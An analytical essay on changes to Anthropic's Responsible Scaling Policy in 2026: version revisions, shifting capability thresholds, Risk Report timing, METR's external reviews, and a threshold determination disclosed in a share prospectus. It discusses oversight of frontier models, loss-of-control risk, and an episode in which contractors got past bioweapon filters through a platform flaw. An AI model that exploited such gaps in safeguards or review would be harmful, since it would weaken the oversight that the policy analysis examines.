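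In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* for The Next Web. Amodei also listed nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially, including keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until it had stronger cyber safeguards. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are ready, or obliged, to withhold it at signs of trouble.

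Anthropic held models back with Mythos after it dropped the promise, but that delay concerned cyberattacks, which are not among the four abilities in version 3.0. The delay is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do in that case, but it gives outsiders no rule for predicting what they will do in the next case.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Defenders of the rewrite reply that Anthropic could always revise its policy, a right it had reserved since 2023. Version 2.0 also replaced the emergency clause with a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. GovAI concludes that the old commitments were all conditional in principle.

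Yet Anthropic did not invoke that exception. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a pause would leave the lead to less careful developers, "has not yet arisen", and it changed the rule in advance. In his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the new permission is much wider. The exception applied only if a competitor had moved first and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small, whereas now Anthropic may reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else.

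Anthropic's staff had also described the promise as firm. Mowshowitz quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger now says he meant only that Anthropic had stated where its lines were, not that it would never move them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he has seen few specific examples of people who made important decisions because of that impression.

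Anthropic did not break its rules by making the change, since the policy allowed revisions, the board approved this one, and Anthropic published it. But that is a poor answer to people who were told to rely on the promise. If a company can withdraw a commitment whenever it decides the commitment is unwise, outsiders can learn little more from it than what the company currently intends.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but thanks it for admitting this before a dangerous model forced it to. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for having promised it. These mixed judgements are more convincing than either a full defence or a charge of concealment, and they affect how to read the new policy. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz describes what remains as soft commitments and aspirational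 goals, with Anthropic deciding for itself what counts as a good argument for safety.

### The legal duty to publish changes

Since January 2026, Anthropic has also had legal duties under California's SB 53. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk.

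These legal duties differ from the ones Anthropic set itself. The RSP requires the company to share a new version by its effective date, which is sooner than the law demands, but does not require it to give reasons for the change. The law also requires risk information with every release. Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, so they would not meet this requirement without the system cards.

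Anthropic meets the law through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the RSP, partly because the law and the RSP define "catastrophic" differently. Under SB 53, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. In version 3.0, Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to its compliance documents.

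The arrangement also means that Anthropic must publish and justify changes to the compliance framework, but could rewrite the RSP without triggering that duty if the framework stayed the same. Calvin called the framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both the framework and the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 applies beyond the framework in one respect, by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

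## April to December 2026: frequent revisions and the timing of risk reports

Version 3.0 lasted five weeks before Anthropic amended it on 2 April 2026. The company made three more amendments by 8 July and recorded all four in the changelog. Some were as minor as the company said, but others moved a threshold or changed who may read the full Risk Reports.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

On the RSP page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance. One defined the AI research threshold more clearly. The other added no obligation but made explicit that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy did not require it. The new threshold definition changed more than this description suggests, since Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that it involves "some substantive changes".

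Version 3.2, on 29 April, tightened the policy on external review of Risk Reports. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the LTBT about the choice of reviewers. It now needs the trust's approval for them, and the trust can request a review even when nothing else in the policy calls for one, though such a review may be private.

On 26 May, in version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. The new wording covers models that can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could go from design to dissemination without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Significant help short of that no longer counts. But the new threshold requires only potential damage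 comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one required far more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. The change narrowed the threshold in the way likely to matter first, since a model will probably be useful to experts before it can replace them.

Version 3.4 was the most mixed revision, and two of its five changes loosened the rules for Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share the unredacted reports with all its regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. But there may now be fewer staff who see the full text, and they are one of the few checks on what the company withholds from the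 public. The second change lets a report describe the situation on a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic said would make thorough reports easier to produce.

However, Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction exists and aim to justify it briefly. It noted that its previous report already met this standard. A fourth change clarified that several outside reviewers may divide a report among themselves. The fifth reworded the AI research threshold again.

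Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on the RSP page later than the one for the August Risk Report.

### Whether the AI research threshold moved

Anthropic first defined the threshold by a historical average. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Because growth compounds, two years of progress at that pace multiply effective compute by

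$$35^2 = 1{,}225,$$

which the company rounded to 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if it brought about that much growth in a single year. Anthropic split off the easier entry-level test in version 2.1 and dropped it in version 3.0.

Version 3.0 did not make clear whether AI had to double the models' rate of progress or the researchers' productivity. These differ because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the models' rate of progress. It also changed the baseline from the historical average to the rate it would expect at present if AI were contributing little to research. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so the baseline is ninefold annual growth and double the pace is 81-fold.

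Although 81 is far below 1,000, the ninefold baseline was only an example, so the figures do not prove that the bar fell. Whether it rose or fell depends on how the pace of progress without AI's help would now compare with the pace between 2018 and 2024.

The July revision is easier to judge. Let $r$ be the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, $r_0$ the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and $r_{\max}$ the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The condition changed from

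$$r \ge 2r_0 \quad\text{to}\quad r \ge 2\max(r_0, r_{\max}).$$

Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year, would by now have slowed to 5 without AI, and is back at 10 because of AI. This counts as a doubling under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 the pace would have to reach 20. Anthropic also used to ask whether a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, and now asks whether this "seems likely". Both edits make the threshold harder to cross.

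Anthropic said it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace may stay constant. The distinction is sensible, and Anthropic explains it at unusual length in the changelog, where it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The timing is more awkward, because version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the coverage date of a report that would have to state whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a test is imminent.

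Models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The wording of this criterion is the same in versions 3.1 and 3.4.

### What Anthropic owed when partners received Mythos

In April 2026, before any general release of its Mythos-class models, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. A post that month on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that the company had an obligation to discuss the model's risks publicly when it gave the partners access.

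The argument depends on the policy's rule for new models between Risk Reports, which in version 3.1 applied "when we publicly deploy a model" significantly more capable than those already covered. It is hard to dispute that Mythos Preview met the capability condition. The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and in August Anthropic used the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as its example of a large jump.

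The word "publicly" is harder to interpret. If access for partners counts as public deployment, the discussion was due at once, but if Mythos was still an internal model, the 30-day limit applied instead. The policy does not define public deployment or mention releases to selected customers. In ordinary usage, a model that most people cannot obtain is not public, but the clause is meant to let outsiders read about a model's risks when people outside the company start using it, which supports the critic's reading. The post is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the clause than as proof of a breach.

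Version 3.3 changed these rules the following month, but Anthropic still has to act when it "publicly" deploys a model and still doesn't define the word. Anthropic now asks whether a model significantly exceeds every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in a system card, instead of only those in the last Risk Report. This avoids repeated analysis, but it also lets Anthropic rely more on system cards, even though it says in the changelog that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness. For internal models, the rule now covers only risks from misalignment and automated research, whereas version 3.1 referred to all the policy's thresholds.

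### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That was ten days before the six-month limit, counting from 24 February, when version 3.0 took effect. The report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the new rule allows.

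Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and opens with a section on changes to the policy since February. The section covers the two reworded thresholds, the coverage dates, the rules on redactions and the new review arrangements. Readers can also learn of the revisions there, but only after they have taken effect.

The report also revealed two models that Anthropic had not released. Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models. Model 2 was better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data. On an internal test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Without the report, outsiders would have judged Anthropic's progress by weaker models than the ones the company was using.

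Anthropic also corrected its first report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in protection on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in the February report, which rated the risk very low. It now rated the February risk as low. A few contractors had also exploited a flaw on these platforms to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic volunteered the embarrassing correction, but readers had relied on the wrong rating for almost six months.

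The delays between release and Risk Report varied widely during 2026:

| Model | Release or use | First Risk Report | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General release, 5 February | February | Three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, April | August | Four months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | August | Two months |
| Models 1 and 2 | Internal use by 15 July | August | At least a month |
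| Claude Mythos 5.1 | System card by 1 September | Too late for August | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hub entry by 2 October | Too late for August | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | System card, 9 November | Too late for August | – |

These waits broke no rule, but they do mean that a customer choosing a new model usually has to rely on the system card.

System cards can also include outside evidence. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, but judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final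 text. These quick checks were much less thorough than METR's reviews of Risk Reports.

The reviews, however, arrive late. On 8 May, when partners already had Mythos, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded to the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

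METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, 16 weeks after the coverage date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI research threshold. In the public report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, as Zinner reports, and thought the public text understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Because the figure is so close to 2, small choices about the baseline can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed, and Anthropic had changed the baseline in July.

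Outsiders cannot redo the calculation. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore learned that well-informed reviewers disagreed with Anthropic's account, but did not have enough information to decide who was right.

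METR's involvement went beyond what the policy required, because Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the AI research threshold. The LTBT had not used its new power to request an outside review either, though Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

### The Roadmap's former goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Each entry gives the old wording, the date Anthropic set the goal, and the target date, so readers can compare the goal with the result. The Roadmap itself includes a log of all changes.

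One archived goal shows how useful this is. In February, Anthropic set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all the outside researchers in its bug bounty programme. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed moderate confidence in meeting it. It declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

The archive keeps the original text, so readers can check how much the achievement covers. In the policy, Anthropic plans to outperform bug bounty participants at testing its "deployment safeguards" in general once it reaches the AI research threshold. The Roadmap goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison Anthropic cites used bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The company may well have met its goal early, but it still has to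 show it has carried out the broader plan.

In the October revision, Anthropic also added a goal to publish a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company argued that rules against releasing dangerous models might not be enough without rules on the speed of research.

### A threshold met in a securities filing

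A few weeks later, Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its share offering, rather than on the RSP page, that it had met the AI research threshold. Zinner traced the announcement through three versions of the text.

In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration of its research until afterwards, and said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it added that it had missed such an acceleration before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it deleted the sentence about current models and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

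The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one it observes, and a forecast about the company's research can be true before any single model meets the threshold. Acting on a forecast is also the cautious choice, because benchmark results show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished. But Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish.

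Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the RSP page, where the company had said it would "inform the public of any developments". Version 3.4 sets no deadline for announcing that Anthropic has met a threshold on the basis of a forecast, but anyone following only the safety documents would have missed the company's most important finding under the policy to date.

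It is also unclear what the finding requires. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research and logging of development work. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and on 10 November it named none that had. Its commitments to delay extend to models that it "will imminently develop", but they still depend on evidence about its competitors. In the filing, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

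On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also said it had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. Amodei presented these measures as voluntary first steps, which the company hoped "to formalize over time", towards the legislation he was proposing. They are therefore not part of the RSP. The policy leaves Anthropic free to take such steps, as version 3.1 had made explicit, and to end them without board approval or a changelog entry.
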